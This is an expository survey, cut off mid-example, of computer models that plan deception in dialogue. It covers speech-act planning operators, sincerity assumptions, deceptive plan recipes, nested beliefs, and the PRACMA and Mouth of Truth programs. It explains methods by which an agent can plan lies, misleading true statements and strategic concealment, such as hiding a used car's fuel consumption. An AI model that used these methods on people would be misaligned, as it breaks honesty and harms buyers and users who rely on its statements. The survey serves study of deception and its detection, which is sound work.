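# Belief-based models of deception in dialogue between artificial agents

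## What does it mean for an artificial agent to deceive a listener?

Belief-based models of deception are computer models of agents that plan messages to change what other agents believe. Researchers in AI planning, dialogue systems and multi-agent systems built most of them between the late 1970s and the early 2000s. In this literature, an agent is a program or a person with beliefs and goals. A program's belief is a proposition it treats as true when reasoning, and its goal is a proposition it tries to make true. Some models are speakers, which choose a message by working out its effect on the agent that receives it. Others are listeners, which decide whether to accept a message they receive.

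Suppose a delivery firm's purchasing program is about to buy a used van from a dealer's sales program. The buyer assumes the engine is sound because the listing mentions no fault, and asks only for the price. In fact, the engine block cracked in June. The dealer's program might answer, "Four thousand, and the engine is sound." It might answer, "Four thousand, and it passed its inspection in March", which is true, but the inspection was before the block cracked. Or it might answer "Four thousand" and say nothing about the engine.

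Deception is any act intended to make a listener hold, or go on holding, a belief that the speaker thinks is false. If the dealer's program knows that the engine is cracked but wants the buyer to think it is sound, it can deceive the buyer in several ways. It lies if it says the engine is sound, and it misleads with a true statement if it brings up the March inspection. If it gives only the price so that the buyer will go on assuming the engine is sound, it deceives by concealment, which means leaving out something the listener would want to know. But if the program says the engine is sound and believes it, perhaps because nobody updated its records, it has made an honest mistake. This is not deception, even though it leaves the buyer just as wrong about the engine.

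These definitions do not depend on the real state of the engine. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) illustrates this with a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. The prisoner believes this is false and wants them to believe it, but the comrade happens to be there. On the traditional definition the prisoner lied, although he deceived nobody about where the comrade was.

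Philosophers usually reserve "deceive" for attempts that succeed. The planning models describe the attempt, since a planner has to choose its message before it can know whether the message will work. Some philosophers also think that a person can lie without intending to deceive, like a guilty witness who denies the crime despite overwhelming evidence and expects no one to believe the denial. Belief-based models can explain little about that kind of lie, because they choose messages to achieve goals for the listener's beliefs, and such a speaker has no such goal.

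### Beliefs about beliefs

Write bel(A, P) for "agent A believes proposition P", goal(A, P) for "agent A wants P to be true", and ¬P for "P is false". The operators nest, so that bel(L, bel(S, P)) means "the listener L believes that the speaker S believes P". That is a nested belief, a belief about a belief. Let P be "the engine is sound" and Q be "the van passed its inspection in March". The four cases then look like this:

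| Case | What S says | What S believes | What S wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | P | bel(S, P) | goal(S, bel(L, P)) |
| Lie | P | bel(S, ¬P) | goal(S, bel(L, P)) |
| Misleading with a true statement | Q | bel(S, Q), bel(S, ¬P), and that hearing Q will keep L believing P | goal(S, bel(L, P)) |
| Concealment | nothing about P | bel(S, ¬P), bel(S, bel(L, P)) | goal(S, bel(L, P)) |

The last column is the same in every row because an honest seller wants to be believed as much as a dishonest one does. The lie and the honest mistake also use the same words. To tell them apart, a listener must infer what the speaker believes, since it cannot observe those beliefs directly.

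A deceiver usually also wants its aim to stay hidden, a goal the table does not show. *Facial Deception in Humans and ECAs* (Poggi, Niewiadomski and Pelachaud, 2008) sets out a definition by Castelfranchi and Poggi that requires this goal. The requirement separates deception from irony, where the speaker says something it thinks false and means the listener to notice. In the lie about the engine, hiding the aim requires a further goal, goal(S, bel(L, bel(S, P))), which is that the buyer think the dealer believes what it is saying. Castelfranchi and Poggi also require the topic to matter to the listener. On their account, a customer who ate a hot dog and tells the cashier it was a hamburger has deceived no one if the two cost the same. A definition that counts concealment as deception needs some condition of this sort, since every speaker leaves out nearly everything it knows.

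Cohen and Perrault (1979), in *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts*, asked how many levels of nested belief an agent needs. Handling a disagreement takes two, since the listener holds both bel(L, ¬P) and bel(L, bel(S, P)). A successful lie takes three, since the liar holds both bel(S, ¬P) and bel(S, bel(L, bel(S, P))). For example, a seller believes that an engine is cracked, but also believes that the buyer takes the seller to think it is sound. A listener that concludes the speaker has lied needs four levels, because it must hold a belief about the liar's three-level belief.

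A listener has practical reasons to work out whether a speaker is mistaken or deceptive. *Mindreading Deception in Dialog* (Isaac and Bridewell, 2014) gives the example of two office workers, Jones and Pratt, discussing a colleague's promotion. Pratt says the colleague got it by flattering the boss, but Jones thinks the colleague earned it. If Pratt is mistaken, Jones can offer evidence. If Pratt is lying, evidence won't help, since Pratt already knows the facts, and Jones would do better to find out what Pratt stands to gain. Pratt could also deceive Jones with a true remark, by mentioning that the colleague flattered the boss while knowing that merit decided the promotion. Or Pratt may neither know nor care why the colleague was promoted, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit. This case fits none of the four rows above, because Pratt has no belief about the promotion for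 the remark to contradict.

### Speech acts as planning operators

The table classifies messages but does not specify how a program can produce one. For that, Cohen and Perrault combined the philosophical theory of speech acts with a piece of engineering. J. L. Austin had argued in 1962 that people do things by speaking, such as requesting, warning and apologising, and in 1969 John Searle had tried to state the conditions under which each of these acts succeeds.

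The engineering was automated planning, in which a planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state of the world to a goal. Each type of action is described by an operator, which lists preconditions (what has to be true before the action) and effects (what becomes true after it). For example, the operator for moving has the precondition that the agent is at the starting place and the effect that the agent is at the destination. The planner can work backwards by finding an operator whose effect is the goal, treating any precondition that does not yet hold as a new goal, and repeating this until all the remaining preconditions already hold.

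Cohen and Perrault wrote speech acts in the same form. Stripped down, and leaving aside the requirement that an agent must want to perform its own acts, their operators for telling somebody something are these:

| Operator | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| INFORM(S, L, P) | bel(S, P) | bel(L, bel(S, P)) |
| CONVINCE(S, L, P) | bel(L, bel(S, P)) | bel(L, P) |

Suppose this time that an honest dealer's program is talking to a buyer who has no view about the engine. The program's goal is bel(L, P). CONVINCE has that effect, so the program adds CONVINCE to its plan. The precondition of CONVINCE, bel(L, bel(S, P)), does not hold yet, so the program also adds INFORM, which would bring it about. INFORM requires bel(S, P), which is already true of an honest dealer with a sound van, so the plan is complete and the program can speak.

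INFORM changes what the buyer believes about the dealer, and through that what the buyer believes about the engine, but the plan leaves the van itself unchanged. In this sense, informing someone is an action on that person's beliefs, and a program can plan it with the same methods it uses to plan physical actions, such as moving the van. Cohen and Perrault split the process into two operators, so that a speaker can inform a listener who understands the assertion but refuses to believe it.

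The weak part is CONVINCE, which makes the listener believe whatever it thinks the speaker believes. Cohen and Perrault conceded that this is not enough to convince anyone. They suggested that a better version would require the listener to know the speaker's reasons, and maybe the reasons for those reasons. They also noted in a footnote the odd consequence that a speaker can end up believing its own lie. If the speaker lies that P and the listener signals that it is convinced, the speaker then thinks that the listener believes P, so CONVINCE applies in the other direction.

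Removing the precondition bel(S, P) from INFORM is enough to let the honest planner lie. A dealer that knows about the crack can then build exactly the same plan. INFORM still has its effect, because that effect concerns only what the buyer thinks the dealer believes.

Concealment is harder to represent as a plan. Cohen and Perrault's planner does not add actions whose effects it believes already hold, so a dealer that wants a buyer to believe the engine is sound plans nothing if it thinks the buyer already believes this. An honest dealer that never thought to mention the engine would also plan nothing, so the plan alone does not distinguish the two. To represent concealment as deliberate, a model has to include the disclosure that the dealer considered and its reason for deciding against it.

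### The sincerity assumption

The precondition that the liar has to delete is an instance of the sincerity assumption, that speakers believe what they assert. Most dialogue and agent systems build in this assumption. It comes partly from Searle, who held that a sincere assertion requires the speaker to believe it, and partly from the philosopher H. P. Grice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Grice held that people in conversation generally follow a Cooperative Principle, which is to contribute what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires. Four maxims spell this out: speakers should avoid conveying what they believe is false or unjustified (Quality), be as informative as the conversation needs (Quantity), be relevant (Relation), and be clear (Manner).

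Grice wanted to explain how people mean more than they say. When Alan asks Barb whether she is going to a party and she says that she has to work, he concludes that she is not going, because otherwise her reply would be irrelevant. The dealer exploits the same reasoning with the remark about March, which deceives only a listener that presumes the speaker is cooperating. The buyer presumes that the dealer would not mention the inspection unless it bore on the van's present condition, and so draws the false conclusion on its own.

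The assumption later became part of a technical standard. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, or FIPA (2002), an association of companies and universities, published a library of message types so that agents from different developers could work together. A speaker may send an "inform" message about P only if bel(S, P) holds and the speaker does not think that the listener already has a view on P. The intended effect is bel(L, P). Another rule allows any agent that observes a message to believe that the lasting preconditions for sending it held, so a listener that receives an "inform" may move directly to bel(L, bel(S, P)). According to FIPA, whether the listener also believes P depends on its trust in the speaker's sincerity and reliability, which seems inconsistent with a rule that already allows it to assume sincerity.

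FIPA acknowledged in a footnote that an agent might not want to be sincere, for example to protect confidential information, but placed such cases outside the specification. It also left open the problem of testing whether a program obeys the formal definitions. A program that lies therefore violates the standard, but the standard contains no test that would detect the violation.

Researchers still had decent reasons to assume sincerity. Nijholt observes in *No Grice* that most researchers on dialogue systems since the 1970s have assumed cooperation, and that Grice's rules look very attractive when a computer already has trouble understanding short, task-oriented commands. Assuming sincerity also avoids a regress of beliefs about beliefs. A blog post, *Hearing is (not necessarily) believing*, considers what listeners can safely infer when Alice tells them that P. They can't infer that P is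 true, since Alice may be mistaken, or that she believes P, since she may be trying to mislead them. They can't even infer that she wants them to believe P, since she may know that they distrust her and expect them to conclude the opposite, and they may know that she knows. A system that assumes sincerity stops at bel(L, bel(S, P)), the listener's belief that the speaker believes P, and continues with the task.

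The assumption that a speaker is telling the truth is probably right most of the time. Poggi and colleagues argue that truth-telling has to be the default among people because if everybody always deceived, nobody could trust anybody and people would lose the benefit of exchanging information.

Assuming sincerity causes problems when the parties' interests diverge. Cohen and Perrault considered only conversations in which the parties cooperate on a task, such as the purchase of an item. The van is also a purchase, but the dealer has good reason to keep quiet about the engine. The same blog post objects that FIPA's sincerity condition makes its language useless for negotiating or for discussing scenarios that nobody believes are real. Programs acting for different owners will often need to do both.

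Some researchers stopped assuming early on that speakers are always sincere. A story-understanding program can't make that assumption if it is to follow a story in which one character tricks another, and Bruce and Newman were analysing characters' interacting plans by 1978. In dialogue systems, Isaac and Bridewell note that Lee adapted ViewGen, a program that ascribes its own beliefs to other agents by default, to distinguish lies from false beliefs. Work on user modelling, the study of how programs represent the people they deal with, led to Mouth of Truth, a program that simulates a listener to choose what to assert and what to hide.

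Researchers on multi-agent systems held the first of a series of workshops on the subject in May 1998. In their call for papers, *Deception, Fraud and Trust in Agent Societies* (1998), the organisers objected that most agent models assume secure and reliable communication, which is rare in real life. Their main concern was electronic commerce, where traders usually never meet. Cristiano Castelfranchi, who has argued that people will design, select or train agents to deceive, chaired the workshop with Yao-Hua Tan. The programme committee included Phil Cohen, who two decades earlier had helped make sincerity a precondition of INFORM.

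## How did the first models represent a deceptive plan?

Some of the earliest notation for deceptive plans came from research on how people understand stories. In the 1970s psychologists often used story grammars, which split a story into a setting and episodes, roughly as a grammar splits a sentence. Bruce (1979), in *Analysis of Interacting Plans as a Guide to the Understanding of Story*, objected that story grammars miss what connects the episodes. Most episodes happen because characters want things from one another, so a reader has to work out their plans and what each character believes about the others' plans. Bruce and Newman (1978) introduced the notation in *Interacting Plans*, and Bruce applied it to a children's story in which a fox and a rooster deceive each other.

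### Two plans that share a step

The notation gives each character a belief space, which holds everything the character believes, including its beliefs about the other character's plans. Part of this is a mutual belief space, which holds what the character thinks they both believe and know they share. When two characters cooperate, their mutual belief spaces match, and an analyst can describe the story without looking at either character's private beliefs. When one character deceives the other, it keeps its real plan private and presents what Bruce calls a virtual plan, which it wants the other to believe but does not intend to carry out.

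In the story, a rooster spends the night in a treetop while his friend, a dog, sleeps in the hollow trunk below. In the morning the rooster crows and a fox hears him. The fox wants to eat him but first has to get him down from the tree, so he praises the rooster's singing and invites him home for breakfast. The fox's two plans run like this:

| Step | Virtual plan | Real plan |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Eat breakfast with the rooster | Eat the rooster for breakfast |
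| The fox praises the singing | A host is being friendly | The rooster comes to trust the fox |
| The fox invites the rooster | The two arrange a meal | The rooster comes to want to leave the tree |
| The rooster leaves the tree | The guest sets out | The rooster is within reach |
| They walk to the fox's house and eat | The meal takes place | This never happens |

Both plans require the rooster to leave the tree, and the fox builds the virtual plan around that step to make it look safe. Bruce describes the method as a general strategy of persuasion, in which a speaker who wants somebody to do A first convinces them that the speaker is friendly, then asks for A or for a larger activity that includes A. The fox asks for breakfast because breakfast includes leaving the tree. A sincere host might say everything the fox says up to that point, so a rooster that only checked whether the fox's remarks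 fitted an invitation to breakfast would find nothing wrong.

This rooster survives because he knows what foxes eat. If he refused the invitation, the fox would probably try something else, so he pretends to believe it and accepts on condition that his friend can come too. He says the friend is asleep in the hollow tree and the fox will have to wake him. The fox, expecting a second rooster, puts his head into the trunk, and the dog catches him by the nose.

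Bruce calls this a double deception, because the rooster deceives the fox partly by pretending that the fox has deceived him. The rooster can't openly interfere with the real plan without showing that he knows about it. Instead, he has to make a request that any guest might make, and that changes the virtual plan in a way that wrecks the real one. He also never says that his friend is a rooster. The fox draws that conclusion himself, much as the van's buyer drew one from hearing about the March inspection.

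Many people, especially young children, see no double deception and think the rooster is a fool who survives by luck. Bruce traces the disagreement to whether readers hold one critical belief, that the rooster knows foxes eat roosters and uses this in his plan.

The notation has several limits as a basis for building a deceiver. It handles two characters well but three badly, and Bruce leaves the dog out of the analysis. It needs a new set of diagrams whenever a character's beliefs change. Most importantly, it shows finished plans and only sketches how a character arrives at them, so a program could use it to record the breakfast invitation but not to generate it.

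### How people read a deceptive plan

*Interpretation and manipulation in human plans* (Newman and Bruce, 1984) continued this line of work. *The Role of Mutual Knowledge in the Development of Perspective Taking* (Newman, 1986) summarises a study of how viewers understood deception in sketches from the children's programme *Sesame Street*. The 48 participants were first graders, older schoolchildren and college students. They watched the puppet Ernie trick his friend Bert, and interviewers stopped the tape to ask what Ernie was trying to do.

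In one sketch Ernie insists that he would share Bert's cookie if it were his own. Bert doubts this. Ernie takes the cookie to demonstrate, has Bert ask him for some, breaks it in two, gives Bert half and walks off eating the rest. About half of the participants, mostly first graders, thought Ernie was sincerely trying to share or to teach Bert to share. The others saw a trick. Newman points out that the second interpretation contains the first, because the sincere plan is the virtual plan, the one Ernie wants Bert to believe in. The youngest viewers had inferred this virtual plan, which fitted what Ernie said.

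In another sketch, Ernie asks Bert to pretend to be angry, explaining that he is trying to imagine what angry people look like. He suggests that Bert pretend Ernie has lost his favourite toy down the sewer. Once Bert is too tired to get angry again, Ernie admits that he really did lose the toy. Nine of the younger children believed Ernie's explanation, and five of those nine thought the confession was a lie meant to get Bert angry once more.

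Those five children were being consistent. They had already explained Ernie's behavior by ascribing a goal to him, and his confession made sense to them only as another way of pursuing that goal. This is a problem for any listener that relies on a coherence check, a test of whether a message fits the speaker's other statements and the beliefs the listener has already ascribed to the speaker. If the deceiver tells its story first, the truth may fail the test. Evidence from a handful of children and a puppet can't establish how often this happens, but it does show the mechanism.

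### Gregory Taylor's recipe for a deception

Gregory Taylor's *Intent to Deceive* (1984) addressed how a deceiver comes up with its plan, a problem that Bruce's notation left open. The three-page paper starts with a brother and sister, John and Mary, who want to watch different television programmes at the same time on their only set. John could threaten to hit Mary, but Mary could tell their mother, who would send him to his room. Mary can plan against John because she knows what he is trying to do. If he hides his intentions, she will plan against the wrong thing or won't plan against him at all.

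Taylor builds a deception from two components. A deception type replaces the speaker's goal with a different goal that is easier to reach or harder to see through. An enablement type then makes the necessary false claim believable. There are eight listed deception types:

| Deception type | What the speaker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Undo an object's preconditions | Convinces the listener that something its plan requires is unusable | Saying a pie is rotten, so as to eat it later |
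| Undo a simple precondition | Removes a location, an object or a piece of knowledge that the plan requires | Getting Mary away from the television |
| Challenge | Dares the listener to do something that includes the wanted action | Betting that a boy can't empty the trash with one arm |
| Demonstration | Asks for a display of skill that includes the wanted action | Asking a robin to sing so that it drops its worm |
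| Common context | Starts a familiar activity and keeps it going until the wanted action happens | The fox's invitation to breakfast |
| Better goal | Suggests something the listener would rather do | Telling Mary about a film star in town |
| Attract attention | Points out something good that the listener could easily get | Money on the ground |
| Crisis | Warns of a threat to something the listener must protect | A danger to the listener's health |

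Taylor gives no example of that type, so the breakfast example comes from Bruce's story. It fits the description exactly. The robin comes from the same 1918 school reader as the fox and the rooster.

In another class of deceptions, the speaker convinces the listener of a false relationship between the listener's goals. In Taylor's example, a wife who dislikes chemicals tells her husband, who is spraying the garden, that pesticides kill cats and that she is thinking of getting a cat. He stops spraying. The paper does not divide this class into types, and Taylor expected it would probably always need more work.

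John's deception of Mary uses two of the eight types and then an enablement type:

1. John wants to watch his programme, so he has to stop Mary from watching hers. To watch television she has to be near it. He picks the type that undoes a simple precondition, and his new goal is to make her leave the room.
2. Mary won't leave just because he asks. He picks the better-goal type and looks for something she would rather do. It should serve the goal she already has, which is entertainment, but it has to be somewhere else and more interesting than her programme. He settles on going to the theatre to see the actor Robert Redford.
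3. Redford is not at the theatre, so John now has to make Mary believe that he is. He picks an enablement type called "others say or do" and mentions that he has seen several girls on their way to the theatre to see Redford. Mary leaves at once.

The other four enablement types are paying the listener a compliment, doing it a favour, showing expertise, and giving specific details of an experience. To show expertise, someone who has secretly unplugged a television might claim to have taken a class on how televisions work and say that this one is broken. Taylor's example of specific details is a woman who wears a locket with a man's picture in it to support her claim that she was once engaged. Some of these types work on the listener's emotions, such as the fear of missing something, while others make the speaker seem friendlier or better informed.

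Cohen and Perrault's CONVINCE operator lacked reasons for belief, and the enablement types supply them. John gives Mary a made-up reason. Asking for reasons before accepting a claim makes a listener harder to deceive only if the deceiver is bad at inventing them.

Eight deception types and five enablement types give 40 possible deceptions for any situation. Taylor says that in most cases only a few of them are "acceptable", but the paper gives no test of acceptability. The count also assumes that each deception uses one type from each list. John's deception uses two deception types, so it isn't among the 40, and longer chains would add many more. The program to generate these deceptions was still being written in 1984, so the paper has no results, and its claims about which deceptions people would believe are guesses, though sensible ones. Taylor planned to cover the eight listed types first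 and eventually connect the program to a story simulator such as Tale-Spin.

Taylor guesses that a longer deception, one that combines more deception types, is more believable because each added type moves the suggestion further from the goal it serves. Mary would be suspicious if John told her to leave the room, but a remark about Robert Redford has no obvious connection with television and makes John look as if he is doing her a favour. In this account, the deceiver plans for believability from the start, along with the false claim.

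This plan would deceive a listener that checks only whether a message sounds likely and whether the speaker seems friendly. It might not deceive one that looks for a motive, meaning a goal of the speaker that would be served if the listener believed the message. Mary already knows that John wants the television. If she asked herself what he would gain by her going to the theatre, she could find the answer in two steps. Taylor says that she is unlikely to see the connection. That may well be true of a person in a hurry, but a program that checks every message for a motive wouldn't obviously have the same limitation.

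Taylor also describes a deception that the eight types could not produce. John hides the television guide, then tells Mary that her programme has been cancelled. The lie is simple, but John has worked out how Mary might check it and has removed the evidence. Taylor leaves open, for future work, how John knew to do that. The answer matters to a listener that uses a plausibility check, a test of whether a message is likely given what the listener already believes. If the speaker controls what the listener can look up, passing the check is only weak evidence that the message is true.

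### How many levels of nested belief does deception need?

John has to think about what Mary believes, and the rooster has to think about what the fox believes that the rooster believes. Programs need some limit on this kind of nesting, or they could go on adding levels forever. Cohen and Perrault put the requirement at three levels for a successful lie and four for a listener that recognises one. Taylor and Carletta (1994), in *Limiting nested beliefs in cooperative dialogue*, asked how few levels a program could manage with if nobody was deceiving anybody. (This is Jasper Taylor, who had also written a dialogue planner called CYNIC that could model deception.)

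The first models simulated a task in which two people have slightly different maps of the same place, and one describes a route for the other to follow. Each simulated agent stores three levels of belief: what is on the maps, what its partner thinks is on them, and what its partner thinks the agent thinks is on them. The program derives deeper beliefs when necessary by assuming that the deepest two stored levels are mutually known. The third level is needed even for some helpful replies. Suppose the follower has just understood a confusing direction, but its partner is about to explain further, thinking the follower is still lost. To plan a helpful "OK, I've got it", the follower has to keep what it understands separate from what its partner thinks it understands, which two levels would not allow.

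Three are enough, according to Taylor and Carletta, because cooperative speakers can clear up confusion more easily by asking each other what they mean, or saying what they think, than by reasoning about it. Newman had similarly argued that people mostly rely on what they take to be shared knowledge, and think about individual mental states only when there is a misunderstanding, a deception or some other contest.

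To show where the limit breaks down, Taylor and Carletta use the phrase "the latest Ford Escort". Ann works at Ford and knows about a secret prototype that is newer than the model in the showrooms. Bob, an industrial spy, breaks in and discovers both the prototype and Ann's involvement with it. He thinks nobody saw him, but Ann watched him on a hidden camera. Let P be "there is a newer Escort than the one in the showrooms":

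| Whose beliefs | Is P true? | Does the other believe P? | Does the other believe that I believe P? | Does the other believe that I believe that the other believes P? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, at first | Yes | No | No | No |
| Bob, after the break-in | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ann, after watching the video | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The program stores the first three answers in each row. In the first two rows the fourth answer repeats the third, so leaving it out loses no information. The fox and the rooster also fit these rows if P is "the fox means to eat the rooster", with the fox in Ann's first position and the rooster in Bob's. Bruce writes out four levels for the rooster, as Cohen and Perrault would, but the fourth adds nothing. Three stored levels can therefore represent an ordinary secret, or even a double deception like the rooster's.

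The trouble starts in the last row, where the third and fourth answers differ. The program cannot keep them apart, so it cannot determine what "the latest Escort" means to Bob, and Ann has to ask him which car he is talking about. That question would be sensible between colleagues, but it gives Ann away if she doesn't want Bob to know that she saw him. She needs to keep using the phrase for the showroom model, as Bob does, while each of them watches the other for any sign of doubt. Taylor and Carletta conclude that programs need to keep deeper beliefs separate only when someone has a goal involving secrecy or deception. They exclude the case of a physics teacher who teaches Newton's mechanics while knowing about Einstein's, because the teacher can admit to the simplification if a student gets suspicious.

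There is no obvious place to stop after four levels of nested belief. CYNIC's example is a joke about two spies. Sergei tells Natasha that a secret weapon is in one city. She assumes that he expects her to disbelieve him and is telling the truth to make her think it is in another, so she concludes that it really is where he said. If he had anticipated this reasoning as well, he would have needed to lie to deceive her.

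Newman describes a children's game with the same structure. An opponent chooses between two cups, one with nickels and one with dimes, and the player tries to predict the choice and empty that cup first. Beginners empty the dime cup, while better players empty the nickel cup because they expect the opponent to foresee the beginner's move. Children between about 10 and 15 often give up in despair, because they realise that the opponent can anticipate every further step.

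Reasoning to the right depth also doesn't help much unless the listener knows something about who lies. *Toward a Unified Model of Deception* (Rose, 1985) shows this with a version of a well-known logic puzzle. A king paints a dot on each of three men's foreheads and tells them that at least one dot is white. Each man can see the others' dots but not his own, and must tell the king its colour. The first and third dots are white and the second is black. The first man says "white" and the second says "black".

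If the third man trusts the other two, he gets the wrong answer. The first man could know that his own dot was white only if he saw two black ones, so the third man concludes that his own is black. But the first man didn't know his colour and lied. Rose therefore models both whether a man lies and whether he expects others to lie. The third man now knows that the first man may be lying, and that the second always lies but believes everybody else. He supposes that his own dot is black and that the first man told the truth. The second man, seeing the black dot and trusting the first man, would have concluded that his own dot was black too. As a constant liar, he would have said anything except "black". But he said "black", so the supposition must be false, which means the third man's dot is white and the first man lied.

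The proof nests beliefs three levels deep, up to what the third man believes the second believes the first believes. It works because the second man always lies and everyone knows it, so his answers reveal what he doesn't believe. If he lied only some of the time, like the first man, the answer "black" would be consistent with either colour and the third man would have to guess.

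## How does a speaker choose what to assert and what to leave out?

Gregory Taylor's method gave a deceiver dozens of possible deceptions but no way to tell which would fool a particular listener. A program can estimate this by predicting the listener's reaction before it speaks. Jameson (1983) took this approach in *Impression Monitoring in Evaluation-Oriented Dialog* with IMP, a program that answers a customer's questions while managing the customer's impression of what is on offer.

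### Trying out a remark before making it

In an evaluation-oriented dialogue, the listener is trying to decide how good something is. IMP predicts how a remark will affect that judgment from what it assumes about the listener's expectations and values. Suppose the van has done 60,000 miles. A buyer that expected 100,000 will think better of the van when it hears this, and a buyer that expected 40,000 will think worse of it. A buyer that wants the van only for its doors won't care about the mileage.

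The program works in a loop:

1. It generates a candidate remark.
2. It predicts how the remark would change the listener's impression, given the listener's assumed expectations and values.
3. It keeps the remark if it likes the predicted change. Otherwise it alters the remark, or drops it and tries another.

Jameson and Wolfgang Wahlster had named this kind of technique an anticipation feedback loop in 1982. Before sending a message, the speaker runs it through some of its own machinery for understanding messages. According to Ndiaye and Jameson, who later extended the method, other programs used such loops for innocent purposes, such as checking that a listener would fill in a shortened sentence correctly or picture a described scene accurately. But a speaker can also use the loop to check whether a listener will misunderstand a remark in a way that is useful to the speaker.

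### When silence counts as an answer

Dropping a remark is not always free, because listeners also have expectations about what a speaker will bother to mention. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A buyer thinks there is a 60% chance that the van has a full service history. It also thinks that a dealer with a full history would mention it 80% of the time, and that a dealer without one would never bring it up. The dealer describes the van and does not mention the service history. The buyer can now work out:

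P(full history | silence) = (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.12 / 0.52 ≈ 0.23

The dealer has said nothing about the history, and the buyer's belief in it has dropped from 60% to 23%. If the buyer thought that dealers mention a full history only 10% of the time, the same silence would leave its belief at about 57%.

The buyer in the first section drew the opposite conclusion from silence, because it expected the listing to mention any fault. Silence is reassuring if the listener expects speakers to volunteer bad news, but worrying if it expects them to volunteer good news. A dealer that wants to conceal a cracked engine therefore has to know what the buyer expects dealers to volunteer, which takes a nested belief about the buyer's view of dealers as well as a belief about its view of the van. The dealer could also try saying little about anything, including the van's good points, so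 that the buyer stops drawing conclusions from its silence.

### Rehearsing the buyer's next question

*Cooperating to Be Noncooperative* (Jameson, Kipper and colleagues, 1994) later applied the loop in an openly competitive setting. Its program, PRACMA, takes part in conversations about a used car and can play either buyer or seller. As the buyer, it tries to form a realistic view of the car despite the seller's biased presentation. As the seller, it builds a model of the buyer and uses that model to choose what to say.

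As the seller, PRACMA has a quick and a careful way of predicting how a comment will change the buyer's opinion. The quick way is to work out how the comment would change its own opinion if it were buying a car. Ndiaye and Jameson use this method for a seller that can't or won't give the conversation much attention. The careful way accounts for differences between seller and buyer. If the comment is about mileage, the seller estimates what mileage the buyer already thinks likely, whether the buyer knows that mileage affects the car's chances of passing its next inspection, and how much the buyer cares about safety and reliability.

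At this stage, PRACMA also takes into account how true each comment is, along with its effect on the buyer and how closely it relates to the current topic, and picks one that does well overall. Truth is therefore only one criterion among several, whereas Cohen and Perrault made sincerity a precondition of INFORM.

A good opinion now can still lead to an awkward question a moment later. To see that coming, PRACMA runs a second complete copy of itself in the role of the buyer. It first gives the copy its best estimates of the real buyer's knowledge and standards. Then, for each comment that makes a good enough impression, it passes the comment to the copy and observes what the copy would say next. Each comment m gets a total score that includes the predicted response r:

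total utility = utility(m) + utility(r)

Praise from the buyer counts in the seller's favour, on the theory that people who hear themselves praise a car come to believe that they like it. A question from the buyer is worth as much to the seller as the best answer the seller could give, so the seller welcomes questions about the car's strengths but not about its weaknesses.

In Ndiaye and Jameson's example, the seller has just mentioned that the car has back seats, and has three related comments to choose from. Saying that the car has four doors makes the best immediate impression. But if the seller mentions the car's size instead, the copy asks how many doors the car has. The seller can then make both points, so it prefers to start with the size.

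That choice assumes that the copy predicts the buyer perfectly. To allow for error, PRACMA can also consider the questions that the copy rated almost as highly as the one it asked, and average their values to the seller. After the comment on size, one of these questions is about fuel consumption, a major weak point of this car, so the comment drops from first place to last.

The seller hides the car's poor fuel consumption by not mentioning its size, a good selling point that could lead the conversation to fuel. The buyer would find nothing to object to in the seller's statements. To detect the concealment, it would have to notice that the seller never mentioned size and connect that omission with fuel consumption.

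The runner-up method considers only responses of the same type as the copy's first choice. If the copy asks a question, the seller prepares for other questions and may overlook the possibility that the buyer will simply say "that's good". Ndiaye and Jameson were experimenting with several differently configured copies to address this. Because running even one copy took a lot of computation, PRACMA decides what type of remark to make before running it, and sometimes detects only afterwards that every remark of that type would be badly received. Ndiaye and Jameson compare this to a person who starts to say something and then has second thoughts.

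PRACMA's treatment of silence is too crude for the service-history example, because it assigns silence an immediate value of zero, whatever the buyer expected to hear. The copy's reaction could correct for this if the copy became suspicious and said so, but the seller can't observe a buyer lowering its opinion without saying so.

The calculation that the seller uses to create a false impression can also help the buyer avoid creating one. Ndiaye and Jameson describe a buyer who would rather not have air conditioning, because it harms the environment. If the buyer first asks whether the car has it, the seller will probably conclude that the buyer values comfort and start listing comfortable features. A buyer who foresees this can save the question until the seller has a better idea of what the buyer wants.

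Ndiaye and Jameson show that the technique can run in a working system, but they report no trial of whether PRACMA's predictions matched the behavior of real buyers. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) return to the same setting. They have language models bargain as buyer and seller over a text channel, and study how honest and how credulous the models are when one side knows more than the other.

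### Moving one belief by way of another

PRACMA's seller wants the buyer to think well of the car. A deceiver often has the narrower aim of getting the listener to believe one particular false proposition. De Rosis, Carofiglio and colleagues (2003) built Mouth of Truth, a simulator of deceptive strategies for this purpose, and described it in *Can Computers Deliberately Deceive?*. They presented it as a challenge to the sincerity assumption in human–computer interaction and multi-agent systems.

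Two earlier papers by members of the same group laid the groundwork. *Exploiting Uncertainty and Incomplete Knowledge in Deceptive Argumentation* (Carofiglio and de Rosis, 2001) is about deceivers that take advantage of what a listener doesn't know or isn't sure about. *Ascribing and Weighting Beliefs in Deceptive Information Exchanges* (Carofiglio, de Rosis and Castelfranchi, 2001) is about the beliefs that one party in an exchange ascribes to the other, and how much weight to give them.

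Mouth of Truth represents the listener's mind as a belief network, a graph of propositions linked by conditional probabilities. When the listener accepts one proposition, the network determines how much the listener's belief in the others should change. The speaker picks a target belief and looks for messages that would change it. The size of the change is the message's impact.

Christian, in *Strategic Deception in Agents*, a 2004 thesis on a different deception program, explains the idea with rain. Somebody who is sure that it has just rained will probably also believe that the ground is wet. The inference also runs the other way, and a deceiver can use it. The numbers below are only illustrative. Suppose the speaker ascribes these beliefs to the listener:

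- P(rain) = 0.3
- P(wet ground | rain) = 0.9
- P(wet ground | no rain) = 0.1

It has not rained, but the speaker wants the listener to think that it has. Before the conversation, the listener's belief that the ground is wet should be:

P(wet) = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34

If the speaker says that the ground is wet and the listener accepts it, then by Bayes' rule:

P(rain | wet) = (0.3 × 0.9) / 0.34 = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79

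The listener's belief in rain has gone from 0.30 to about 0.79, and the speaker never said that it rained. The speaker can compare this message with the alternatives:

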